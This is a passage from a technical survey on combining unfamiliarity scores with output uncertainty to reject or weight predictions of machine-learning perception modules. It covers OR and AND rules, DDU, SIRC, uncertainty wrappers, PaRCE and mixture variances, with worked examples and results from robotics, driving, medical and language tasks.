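The table keeps the thresholds fixed, which favors OR on misses and AND on false alarms. An engineer who can tolerate a total false-alarm rate of 5 percent could allow each signal 2.5 percent under OR. Under AND, each signal could have a rate of about 22 percent if the false alarms were independent, because 0.22² is about 0.05. A fair comparison therefore measures misses at the same total false-alarm rate.

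Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, write the OR rule for a classifier as

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ > δₐ or max qᵢ(x) < δₑ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, qᵢ is the density of that class's training data, and δₐ and δₑ are the thresholds. They illustrate it with two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of unfamiliar points. The Mahalanobis distance caught only the cluster far from the training data, and the softmax score caught only points near the boundary between the classes. Together they caught 63 percent of the unfamiliar points while accepting 95 percent of the familiar ones. A different pair, which combined a reconstruction error with disagreement among the labels of the nearest neighbors, caught 96 percent. The choice of scores thus made a large difference even with one signal of each kind. In their experiments,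 Kaur and colleagues replaced the strict OR with a weighted sum, so their results on photographs do not test the two-threshold rule itself.

### Opposite results on robots

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared OR and AND as rules for combining an unfamiliarity score with output uncertainty. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. They measured unfamiliarity by the error of a second network, which they trained on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network. This error tends to grow on observations unlike those in the successful runs. They measured output uncertainty by sampling many possible movement sequences from the policy and computing their entropy. They summed each score over a short sliding window.

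The five tasks included folding a rope into a pretzel shape and stacking blocks, and the researchers induced failures by changing details such as block size. The constant threshold in the table applies to the highest score in a whole run, while the time-varying one is a separate quantile for each moment. The time-varying threshold produces more false alarms because a run has many moments at which it can cross it.

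| Threshold | Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying | AND | 91% | 35% |
| Time-varying | OR | 100% | 95% |
| Constant | AND | 59% | 13% |
| Constant | OR | 93% | 57% |

AND had higher balanced accuracy than OR with either threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The policy could handle many of the altered scenes even though they were unfamiliar, and requiring high action entropy as well removed many of those false alarms. Römer and colleagues still recommend OR where a failure could injure people or damage expensive objects, because it catches more failures and catches them earlier.

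An October 2026 comparison favored the OR rule. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor, ReAP, that combines two failure predictors rather than an unfamiliarity score and an output uncertainty. One, the detector, estimates from the current image whether the run is failing. The other forecasts how the proposed movement will change the scene and estimates the risk in that forecast. The researchers trained both on failed and successful runs.

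They tested four combinations of policy and benchmark with a form of balanced accuracy that gives more credit for earlier detection. OR scored between 0.02 and 0.05 higher than AND in every combination. It also had the higher ordinary balanced accuracy in three of the four. For one policy, OpenVLA, they counted the alarms in 75 failed and 75 successful runs:

| Alarm | Failed runs | Successful runs |
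|---|---|---|
| Both predictors | 41 | 6 |
| Forecast only | 17 | 7 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 |

Rejecting an output when either predictor raised an alarm (OR) caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring both alarms (AND) caught 41 with 6. The forecast missed 17 failures and the detector missed 30. Both missed the same 13 failures, compared with about 7 if their misses had been independent. Each predictor had a nominal false-alarm rate of 15 percent. If both met that rate exactly, the OR rule's false-alarm rate would be at most 30 percent, and the measured rate was 28 percent.

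The opposite results may be due to the different kinds of signal. An alarm from a predictor trained on failures is already evidence of failure, while unfamiliarity alone may be harmless. The AND rules also differed. Römer and colleagues required both scores to be high at the same time, but Liu and colleagues required only that each predictor had raised an alarm at some point in the run. Neither group compared the rules at equal total false-alarm rates. When Liu and colleagues ran the monitor of Römer and colleagues on OpenVLA, it had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.81 against 0.77) but raised alarms later, on average 81 percent of the way through a failed run, against 33 percent for ReAP, with a missed failure counted as 100 percent.

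### Screening the input first

A serial rule checks the input before the module runs and checks the output only if the input passes. With the same thresholds, it rejects the same cases as OR, so its misses and false alarms are the same, but it can reject a bad input sooner. On the hardware of Liu and colleagues, the detector took about 10 milliseconds, while the policy and the forecast together took 81, so the image check can raise an alarm before the policy has proposed a movement. The disadvantage is that the system has no output for a rejected input, even if the module would have handled it correctly.

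Engineers can set the second threshold using only familiar inputs that pass the first check. If each check then flags 5 percent of the familiar inputs it receives, the module rejects 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 percent, of all familiar inputs, regardless of how the two scores are related.

Another serial rule, an AND rule, runs a computationally intensive ensemble only on inputs that look unfamiliar and rejects an input if the networks' outputs disagree. It saves most of the computation, but it accepts the dark patch, which looks familiar and so never reaches the ensemble.

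Scores from image statistics, autoencoders and flows can screen an input without running the module, but a distance in the module's own features requires running most of the module first.

### Density first, entropy second

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, obtains both signals from one pass through one classifier. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, first train the classifier and then fit one normal distribution per class to its features z. The density of a new input's features is

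q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y),

where q(y) is the share of class y in the training data. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is not to be trusted. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

The module should reject an input if its density is too low or its output entropy is too high, and the order of these checks does not change which inputs it rejects. The order matters for interpreting the entropy, because training gives the softmax output a meaning only on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, networks trained on the same data can have high, low or intermediate entropy. A low entropy therefore must not offset a low density, as it could if the rule averaged the two scores.

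The averaged predictions for the trailer and the dark patch both have an entropy of about 1 bit, but the individual networks' predictions average only 0.55 bits for the trailer and almost 1 bit for the dark patch. A typical single network's prediction is therefore more certain for the trailer, the image on which the networks' predictions disagree most. The first network gives the trailer a 0.95 probability of being an obstacle, which corresponds to an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy but the networks' predictions disagree more on one of them, at least one network must have lower entropy on that input.

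Density has the opposite weakness, since it does not distinguish clear familiar inputs from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated both weaknesses by adding ambiguous digits to a standard set of handwritten ones and using pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but varied widely for clothing. Density separated clothing from digits, but the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped.

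The density is useful only if the features preserve differences between inputs. Otherwise an unfamiliar image can have the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. DDU therefore aims for

K₁ d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ d(x, x′),

where f computes the features, d is a distance, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from having large effects. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

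For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.979 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the density's AUROC was only 0.594 for a network with residual connections and 0.517 for one without.

Software can also leave out the first step, the density check. In the package of Hofman and colleagues, the default version of DDU returns density and entropy separately, with no combined score, and the package uses only the softmax entropy to decide which predictions to reject.

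### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Two separate thresholds ignore near misses. An input that is almost unfamiliar enough and almost uncertain enough to reject passes both checks, even if the combined risk is too high. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake:

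- Rejecting a familiar input costs c_in.
- Accepting an unfamiliar input costs c_out.
- Accepting a wrong prediction on a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out.

Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at x, and let max p(y|x) be the true probability of the most likely label for a familiar input. If the classifier predicts that label, it is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y|x). Accepting at x therefore contributes

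(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − max p(y|x)) P_in(x) + c_out P_out(x)

to the expected cost, and rejecting contributes c_in P_in(x). The best rule chooses the smaller contribution at every x. Dividing by P_in(x) gives the condition for rejection:

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − max p(y|x)) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

Suppose c_in = 0.1, c_out = 0.3, the top probability is 0.95, and the density ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) is 0.3. The first term is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each is below 0.1, so neither would lead to rejection alone. Their sum is 0.12, so the rule rejects the output.

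With these costs, the best rule rejects an output for doubt alone when the error probability exceeds 0.1/0.6, or 0.167, and for unfamiliarity alone when the density ratio exceeds 0.1/0.3, or 0.333. An OR rule with these two thresholds accepts every output in the rectangle they bound. The best rule accepts only the half of that rectangle below the diagonal, where the two values are low enough in combination.

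Two older rules are special cases. If c_out = 0, only uncertainty about the label matters, and the system follows Chow's rule from 1970, which rejects when 1 − max p(y|x) exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in + c_out = 1, classification errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, so only the density ratio matters.

The derivation also shows why confidence alone is not enough, even when a classifier estimates its probabilities perfectly. Suppose an image has a 90 percent chance of showing a class that was not in the training data, a 9 percent chance of showing a truck and a 1 percent chance of showing a car. A classifier trained only on trucks and cars splits all the probability between those two classes, so its confidence in "truck" is 0.09/0.10, or 90 percent, which does not reflect the chance that the image shows neither.

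### The missing distribution

The weak point of the cost-optimal rule is P_out, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs that a system will encounter, because nobody knows it. Suppose again that familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If unfamiliar inputs have mean 2 and the same variance, the density ratio at x = 0.4 is exp(−1.2), or 0.30, as in the worked example, where the rule rejected the output. If their mean is −2, the ratio is exp(−2.8), or 0.06. The second term then falls to 0.018 and the sum to 0.048, so the rule accepts the same prediction for the same input. c_out must also reflect both how often unfamiliar inputs occur, which is unknown too, and how much harm they cause.

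Narasimhan and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first replaces the density ratio with an existing unfamiliarity score and the true label probabilities with the softmax output. It requires only familiar data, but most such scores don't estimate a density ratio, so their scale is arbitrary. The second trains a network to distinguish familiar inputs from an unlabeled sample collected in use, which contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and then corrects for the proportion of the sample that is familiar.

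The learned ratio tended to work better when the collected sample resembled the later unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it gave the best result on five of seven test sets when the collected sample came from the same source as the test set. When the sources differed, it was best in three of ten comparisons, and the substitute that uses no unfamiliar data was best in the other seven.

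### Softmax confidence as the main term

Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC, avoids estimating P_out. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from a softmax confidence S₁, such as the top probability, and add a score S₂ that is lower for unfamiliar inputs:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁)(1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a])).

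The system rejects outputs with a low C. The first bracket is the uncertainty in the softmax output, for example 1 − max p, and the second bracket multiplies it. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. Computing a and b requires only familiar data.

| Position of S₂ | Multiplier | Doubt of 0.05 becomes | Doubt of 0.001 becomes |
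|---|---|---|---|
| At the familiar mean | 1.05 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 6 standard deviations below | 21.1 | 1.05 | 0.021 |

For familiar inputs, SIRC behaves almost exactly like softmax confidence. If the system rejects predictions whose adjusted doubt exceeds 0.08, it rejects the less confident prediction once S₂ is three standard deviations below its mean, but accepts the more confident one even at six.

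Xia and Bouganis keep confidence as the main term because training fits the softmax output to the label probabilities of familiar data, so it should separate right from wrong predictions well on that data. A score that detects unfamiliar inputs better can be worse at this. In their tests on 200 ImageNet classes, the top probability separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.904. The energy score reached only 0.821, although it was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Part of its apparent advantage in OOD detection came from scoring wrong predictions on familiar images more like right ones, which makes errors harder to reject.

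One choice for S₂ was the residual, which measures how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the features of familiar images mainly vary. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of correct predictions on familiar images, softmax entropy alone accepted 38 percent of unfamiliar images, averaged over nine datasets. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepted 30 percent, and it separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images about as well as entropy alone. The gain varied widely across datasets. For random noise, the share accepted fell from 52 to 5 percent, but for classes closely related to the familiar ones it stayed at about 59 percent. On colonoscopy images, the residual alone was worse than chance, yet SIRC performed almost as well as entropy alone.

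Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the cost-optimal rule does not multiply the two scores. In the worked example, the optimal rule rejects any input with a density ratio above 0.333, however confident the classifier is. SIRC may still accept such an input because it multiplies by the classifier's doubt, which can be close to zero. Their additive rule, when it used the residual, had the lowest cost on five of eight unfamiliar datasets for ImageNet. But on ImageNet-O its cost was 0.378, compared with 0.327 for SIRC with the same residual and 0.325 for softmax confidence alone. An additive rule is more sensitive than SIRC to the quality of the second score.

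SIRC also fails if softmax confidence is misleading on familiar data. In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on 25,596 chest X-rays and counted the quarter of predictions with the largest squared errors as failures. Low confidence identified failures with an AUROC of 0.401 and high entropy with 0.177, both worse than chance. They attribute this to overconfidence caused by the training method. On ImageNet, low confidence reached 0.913 to 0.923. Reversing the sign of the entropy would have given 0.823 on the X-rays, but developers would need labeled errors to discover that. They need to check that confidence falls when the module is wrong before making it the main term.

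### The best score depends on the task

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (July 2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues compare the optimal scores for several tasks. At each input, let A be the expected error of the best possible predictor and E the actual module's additional error, which they call regret. The module's total expected error is A + E.

Suppose a system should accept as many familiar inputs as possible while keeping both the average error and the average regret below set limits. If the error limit has weight μ and the regret limit has weight ν, each accepted input has a penalty of μ(A + E) + νE. This equals μA + (μ + ν)E, so regret never has less weight than unavoidable error. After rescaling, the rule rejects when

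(1 − λ)A + λE > τ, with λ between 1/2 and 1,

where τ is the threshold. With λ = 1/2, only total error matters. With λ = 1, only regret does. For the dark patch, even the best predictor would be wrong half the time, so A is 0.5 and E is about 0. A system that wants to avoid errors should reject it, but one that wants to find errors a better detector could avoid should not.

| Task | Optimal score |
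|---|---|
| Avoid errors on familiar inputs | A + E |
| Avoid errors that a better predictor would not make | E |
| Limit both | (1 − λ)A + λE |
| Recognize unfamiliar inputs | P_out(x)/P_in(x) |
| Choose the next image to label | Expected fall in error after retraining |

These differences also affected which methods performed best. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 photographs that each had about fifty human labels, which let them estimate A. The ranking by regret had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for avoiding errors, but only 0.18 with the ranking for near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking for far-OOD detection (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). A benchmark for recognizing unfamiliar images would have been a poor guide to which method best finds a module's avoidable errors.

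The optimal scores also assume that A and E are known exactly. Separate estimates of A and E should have been most useful on two datasets where total error and regret ordered the images differently. But even with weights chosen on the test data, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 4 percent closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone on one dataset, and 9 percent closer on the other.

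## How can both signals be turned into one uncertainty value?

Rules that only accept or reject an output discard the degree of doubt. A planner that receives a probability of error, or an error margin in meters, can respond in proportion, for example by slowing down a little. But an unfamiliarity score and an output variance have different units, so engineers must convert them to a common scale before combining them.

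### The probability that an output is wrong

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that estimates the probability that a module's current output is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the idea, using traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper treats the module as a black box and can use information the module does not receive, such as a rain sensor reading or a GPS position. According to Kläs, the wrapper is separate because training tends to make a network discard information such as an image's low resolution, which is useful for predicting errors but not for recognizing the object.

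The wrapper estimates two probabilities. One is u_scope, the probability that the system is outside its operational design domain. The wrapper calculates it from facts that a scope model gathers about where and how the system is operating. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The wrapper can check fixed limits, such as the borders of Germany, or calculate how similar the current data are to the data from development. An unfamiliarity score would work for the second method.

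A quality model measures conditions that make inputs difficult even inside the domain, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then uses yes/no tests on these conditions to group the input with others that have a similar error rate, and u_quality comes from that group's error rate. Engineers could also add the module's own output uncertainty to the tree as another factor, though the standard design doesn't include it.

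Here u_quality is the probability of an error given that the input is inside the domain. The probability that the input is inside and the output is correct is therefore (1 − u_scope)(1 − u_quality). Without a representative sample of inputs from outside, Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that every output there is wrong. This gives

u = 1 − (1 − u_scope)(1 − u_quality).

With u_scope = 0.05 and u_quality = 0.08, u is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.126. The formula does not require the two uncertainties to be independent, because u_quality applies only to inputs inside the domain. The wrapper's value is an upper limit because it counts every input outside the domain as an error. If the module were right on half of those inputs, the probability of error would be 0.025 + 0.076 = 0.101.

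Multiplying the uncertainties would give 0.004, which is far too low because either problem is enough to make the output unreliable. Multiplication suits cases where several answers to the same question would all have to be wrong. Groß and colleagues consider a car that photographs the same traffic sign repeatedly as it approaches. If the uncertainties for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the product is 0.006. But a dirty lens may affect all the images, so their errors are not independent. Taking the lowest value, 0.1, tends to select overconfident estimates, while taking the highest, 0.3, may be too cautious to be useful. Groß and colleagues instead train a second tree on features of the whole series, such as how many earlier answers agree with the current one.

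*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* applies the wrapper's formula before a car is on the road. In its example, the probability that a module misses a stop sign without giving a warning must stay below 0.002. If the car never leaves the module's domain, the module must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs. The limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2 percent of the images, because the requirement must hold with 99.99 percent confidence. If the probability of being outside the domain is 0.0005, the permitted error rate inside it falls to about 0.0015.

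A GPS check can reduce that allowance. If half of the out-of-domain cases are drives abroad and the check catches 99 percent of them, the probability of an undetected case falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. The paper does not reduce the allowance for a learned unfamiliarity detector, whose detection rate is unknown, but still recommends using one as a last line of defense.

### What the decision tree can support

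Engineers grow the tree on one set of data and calibrate it on another. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, receives an upper limit on its error rate at a chosen confidence level CL. If a leaf contains n calibration cases and no errors, the exact binomial limit is

u = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n).

If no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99.99 percent confidence is 8.8 percent for 100 cases and 0.9 percent for 1,000. A wrapper can therefore report low uncertainty only for conditions that the calibration data cover well.

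The estimates also jump at the boundaries between leaves. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian detector's uncertainty rises from 16 to 43 percent when the distance to the pedestrian changes from 11.450 to 11.451 meters. The study tested five smoother alternatives on images from a driving simulator, with about 400,000 cases for evaluation. It compared the methods by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower scores are better, and always giving the overall error rate as the estimate would score 0.203.

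The single tree scored 0.122. A random forest, which averages many trees, did slightly better at 0.119, and the other four alternatives did worse, scoring between 0.136 and 0.163. But underestimated errors contributed 0.059 to the forest's score, compared with less than 0.000001 to the single tree's. In a safety monitor, underestimating errors is a worse defect than producing estimates that jump, although a planner may prefer smooth ones.

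In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for networks that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 healthy donors. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, the Brier score improved from 0.0031 with a basic wrapper to 0.0028 with their best one. They left out the scope model because all the samples came from the intended use, so these results concern u_quality alone. For future scope models, they suggest checking each cell's measurements for OOD values.

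### Confidence times familiarity

*PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) applies similar algebra to an image classifier. It multiplies the classifier's confidence by an estimated probability that the image is in-distribution. The product is meant as a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer, because the method treats every answer on an out-of-distribution image as wrong.

The second factor comes from an autoencoder whose encoder has the same architecture as the classifier. Pohland and Tomlin run it on familiar images held out from training and fit a normal distribution to the reconstruction errors of each class c, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c. The combined score is

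C(x) = p_max Σ p_c [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)],

where ℓ is the reconstruction error of the new image, p_c is the softmax probability of class c, p_max is the largest of these probabilities, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The bracket is close to 1 for ordinary errors and falls to one half when ℓ reaches 2μ_c + zσ_c. Suppose p_max is 0.95, z is 0, and every class has a mean error of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01. An image with an error of 0.04 then scores 0.95, one with an error of 0.08 scores 0.48, and one with an error of 0.09 scores 0.15.

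Pohland and Tomlin choose z so that the average score on the held-out images matches the classifier's accuracy. Because z is a single number, it can correct the average but not each image's score. If the classifier is right on 90 percent of these images but has an average confidence of 99 percent, the second factor must average about 0.91, even though every image is familiar. The second factor then corrects for overconfidence as well as measuring unfamiliarity. The calibration also uses no unfamiliar images, so a score of 0.3 on such images may not mean that 30 percent of the answers are correct.

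They tested the score on three datasets. One classifier learned from simulated images of an uninhabited moon, then received images of an inhabited one. Another learned from German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, then received 20 km/h signs. The third learned from images of a park's forest and grass areas, then received images of its pavilion. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers on familiar images from wrong answers on familiar images and from unfamiliar images.

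| Dataset | Comparison | PaRCE | Softmax confidence | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Correct vs. wrong | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Moon | Correct vs. unfamiliar | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Speed limits | Correct vs. wrong | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Speed limits | Correct vs. unfamiliar | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Park | Correct vs. wrong | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Park | Correct vs. unfamiliar | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

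The combined score was much better than softmax confidence at recognizing the new lunar and park scenes, but worse at finding errors on familiar images from those places. On familiar park images, it found errors little better than chance. On speed-limit signs, it added nothing to softmax confidence. A 20 km/h sign looks much like the other signs, so the autoencoder may have reconstructed it about as well as a familiar one.

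PaRCE had a clearer advantage when Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixel size of familiar images. Its AUROC for separating changes that left accuracy high from changes that made it low was 0.83 to 0.87 across the three datasets, while the best of the eleven other methods reached 0.68, 0.81 and 0.70. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) reports that a planner using this kind of score had far fewer collisions with unfamiliar obstacles than one without it.

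### Adding ranks

Engineers can also put both signals on the same scale, from 0 to 1, by replacing each score with its percentile rank, the share of reference inputs with a lower score.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did this for networks that summarize or translate text. Their output uncertainty was perplexity, which is high when a network assigns a low probability to the words it produces. They measured unfamiliarity from the network's features z of the input or output text:

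RMD = M(z) − M₀(z),

where M is the Mahalanobis distance to the training texts and M₀ is the distance to a broad collection of web text. A positive value means that the text fits the general collection better than the training texts.

A summarizer trained on BBC articles often produced only a copyright notice for CNN articles. Perplexity was poor at detecting such unfamiliar texts. On a test set from CNN and the Daily Mail, its AUROC was 0.424, worse than chance, while RMD on the output text reached 0.958. Ren and colleagues added the percentile ranks of perplexity and RMD and rejected the outputs with the highest sums. Perplexity alone predicted quality reasonably well on familiar texts, but the combined score predicted it much better on texts from other sources.

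The sum cannot correct for an unfamiliarity score that fails. When the translation network received legal texts, RMD had an AUROC of only 0.389 on the input and 0.355 on the output. These texts shared many words with the training data, which may explain why RMD scored them as familiar.

Hybrid uncertainty quantification, or HUQ, gives the ranks adjustable weights:

U = (1 − α)·rank(epistemic) + α·rank(aleatoric), with α between 0 and 1.

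Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues developed HUQ in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023). It is meant for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people often disagree about the right label, and it outperformed earlier methods on them. The epistemic score can measure unfamiliarity as a distance in feature space. HUQ uses the weighted sum only for inputs whose epistemic score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it treats the input as familiar and uses only the aleatoric rank.

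A weighted sum lets a low rank offset a high one. Suppose one input has an epistemic rank of 0.99 and an aleatoric rank of 0.10, while another has a rank of 0.60 on both. If the weight on the aleatoric rank, α, is 0.5, their values are 0.545 and 0.60, so a system would reject the second input first. If α is 0.2, the values are 0.81 and 0.60, and the order reverses.

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) revised the method for medical texts. Their version, HUQ-2, squares the ranks and weights them differently. Squaring makes extreme ranks count for more. In the example, the average of the squared ranks is 0.495 for the first input and 0.36 for the second, so the first would now be rejected before the second even with equal weights. They tested it on tasks that included predicting deaths from hospital records and assigning diagnosis codes. Hybrid scores improved the choice of which predictions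 to reject on some datasets but did worse than single scores on others. Choosing the weights also requires a validation set with known errors, and that set may contain few unfamiliar inputs.

Ranks discard the distances between scores. If the reference scores run from 1 to 3, new scores of 4 and 4,000 both get the highest rank, 1. Ranks also discard the overall level of risk. Even if a module is wrong only once in a million inputs, about one familiar input in a hundred has a rank of 0.99 or more. Ranks can therefore show which 10 percent of inputs to reject first, but not whether any of them are dangerous enough to reject. Ranks also depend on the reference set, so if engineers recompute them during a week of snow, half of the snowy images will fall below the median and look unremarkable.

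### A variance with a fallback belief

When a module estimates a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, the system can express both kinds of uncertainty as one variance. Suppose the estimate has mean μ and variance σ² if the input is within the module's scope. With probability q, the input is outside the scope and the estimate is worthless. The system then falls back on a broad distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², such as the distribution of all obstacle distances in recorded drives.

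The law of total variance applies to these two cases just as it does to the networks in an ensemble. The overall mean is

m = (1 − q)μ + qμ₀.

The average variance within the cases is (1 − q)σ² + qσ₀². The variance between their means is

(1 − q)(μ − m)² + q(μ₀ − m)².

Since μ − m = q(μ − μ₀) and μ₀ − m = (1 − q)(μ₀ − μ), this simplifies to q(1 − q)(μ − μ₀)². The total is therefore

V = (1 − q)σ² + qσ₀² + q(1 − q)(μ − μ₀)².

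Suppose the module estimates 20 meters with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fallback belief is 30 meters with a standard deviation of 15, and q is 0.1. The three terms are 0.225, 22.5 and 9, which add up to a variance of 31.7 square meters. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 5.6 meters, and the mean moves from 20 to 21.

Almost all of this variance comes from q and the fallback belief. Doubling the module's own standard deviation to 1 meter would raise the total standard deviation only to 5.7 meters, while reducing q to 0.01 would lower it to 1.9 meters. Engineers who use this formula therefore need to choose q and σ₀ at least as carefully as they estimate σ.

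The variance also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with a mean of 21 meters and a standard deviation of 5.6 meters gives a 14 percent chance that the obstacle is between 19 and 21 meters away, but the mixture gives 86 percent because the module is probably right. The mixture also gives a 1.6 percent chance that the obstacle is more than 45 meters away, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for the normal distribution. A planner that can use the whole mixture should receive it instead of the variance alone.

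### Why a raw score cannot be added to a variance

Adding the unfamiliarity score directly to the variance, without q, is a mistake because the choice of unit can then change which output the system trusts. The variance of a distance has a unit, such as square meters, while the score usually has none. Suppose one image has a variance of 0.25 square meters and an unfamiliarity score of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 square meter and a score of 0.1. The sums are 1.15 and 1.10, so the first image looks more uncertain. In square centimeters, the variances become 2,500 and 10,000 while the scores stay the same, so the second image looks about four times as uncertain as the first.

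Uncertainties can be added if they are parts of the same quantity. For example, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds variances for regression, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adds entropy terms for classification. The mixture formula also meets this condition because it multiplies variances by q, which has no units, so the results are still variances.

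A weighted sum σ² + λs, where s is the unfamiliarity score, can be meaningful if engineers estimate λ from data. Then λ is the additional squared error, in square meters, associated with each one-unit increase in the score. Engineers need unfamiliar inputs with known correct answers to estimate λ, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

### How common unfamiliar inputs are

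Even a detector with known error rates does not determine q. Suppose it flags 80 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, or base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged input is unfamiliar:

q = 0.8π/(0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)).

If 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, q is 0.008/0.0575, or about 14 percent. If 10 percent are, q is 0.08/0.125, or 64 percent. The table shows the distance example with these values of q and with the values for an input that the detector does not flag.

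| Unfamiliar inputs | Detector | q | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No alarm | 0.2% | 1.0 m |
| 1% | Alarm | 14% | 6.6 m |
| 10% | No alarm | 2.3% | 2.8 m |
| 10% | Alarm | 64% | 12.9 m |

The same alarm thus corresponds to very different margins of error. When unfamiliar inputs are common, the margin should be wide even without an alarm, because the detector misses a fifth of them. The calculation also treats the module's estimate as worthless on every unfamiliar input. If the module could handle half of them, whether flagged or not, q should be half as large.

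A p-value cannot replace this calculation because it depends only on familiar inputs. PaRCE's in-distribution factor has the same limitation, since it depends on the reconstruction errors of familiar images and includes no base rate. The wrapper's u_scope also needs a base rate if it comes from a similarity score instead of a direct check of location.

The base rate is hard to measure, and it changes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* concludes that the probability of being out of scope usually has to come partly from expert judgment, and that these estimates should be pessimistic. For its stop-sign module, the paper lets the probability increase over time, based on where the cars have driven and how often traffic signs have changed. A car's first winter could raise the rate much faster. Engineers who are unsure of π can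 calculate the margin for each value they consider plausible and use the widest margin.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The mixture formula also requires σ² to be the variance for inputs within the module's scope, but an ensemble's total variance may already include disagreement due to unfamiliarity. Suppose the total is 36 square meters, of which 0.25 is noise and the rest is disagreement caused by the obstacle being unfamiliar. With q = 0.1 and the same fallback belief, setting σ² to 36 gives a standard deviation of 8.0 meters, while setting it to 0.25 gives 5.6 meters. The larger figure counts the unfamiliarity twice, through the disagreement and through q. Removing all disagreement from σ² would also be wrong, because networks can disagree about inputs that are within the scope but rare in the training data.

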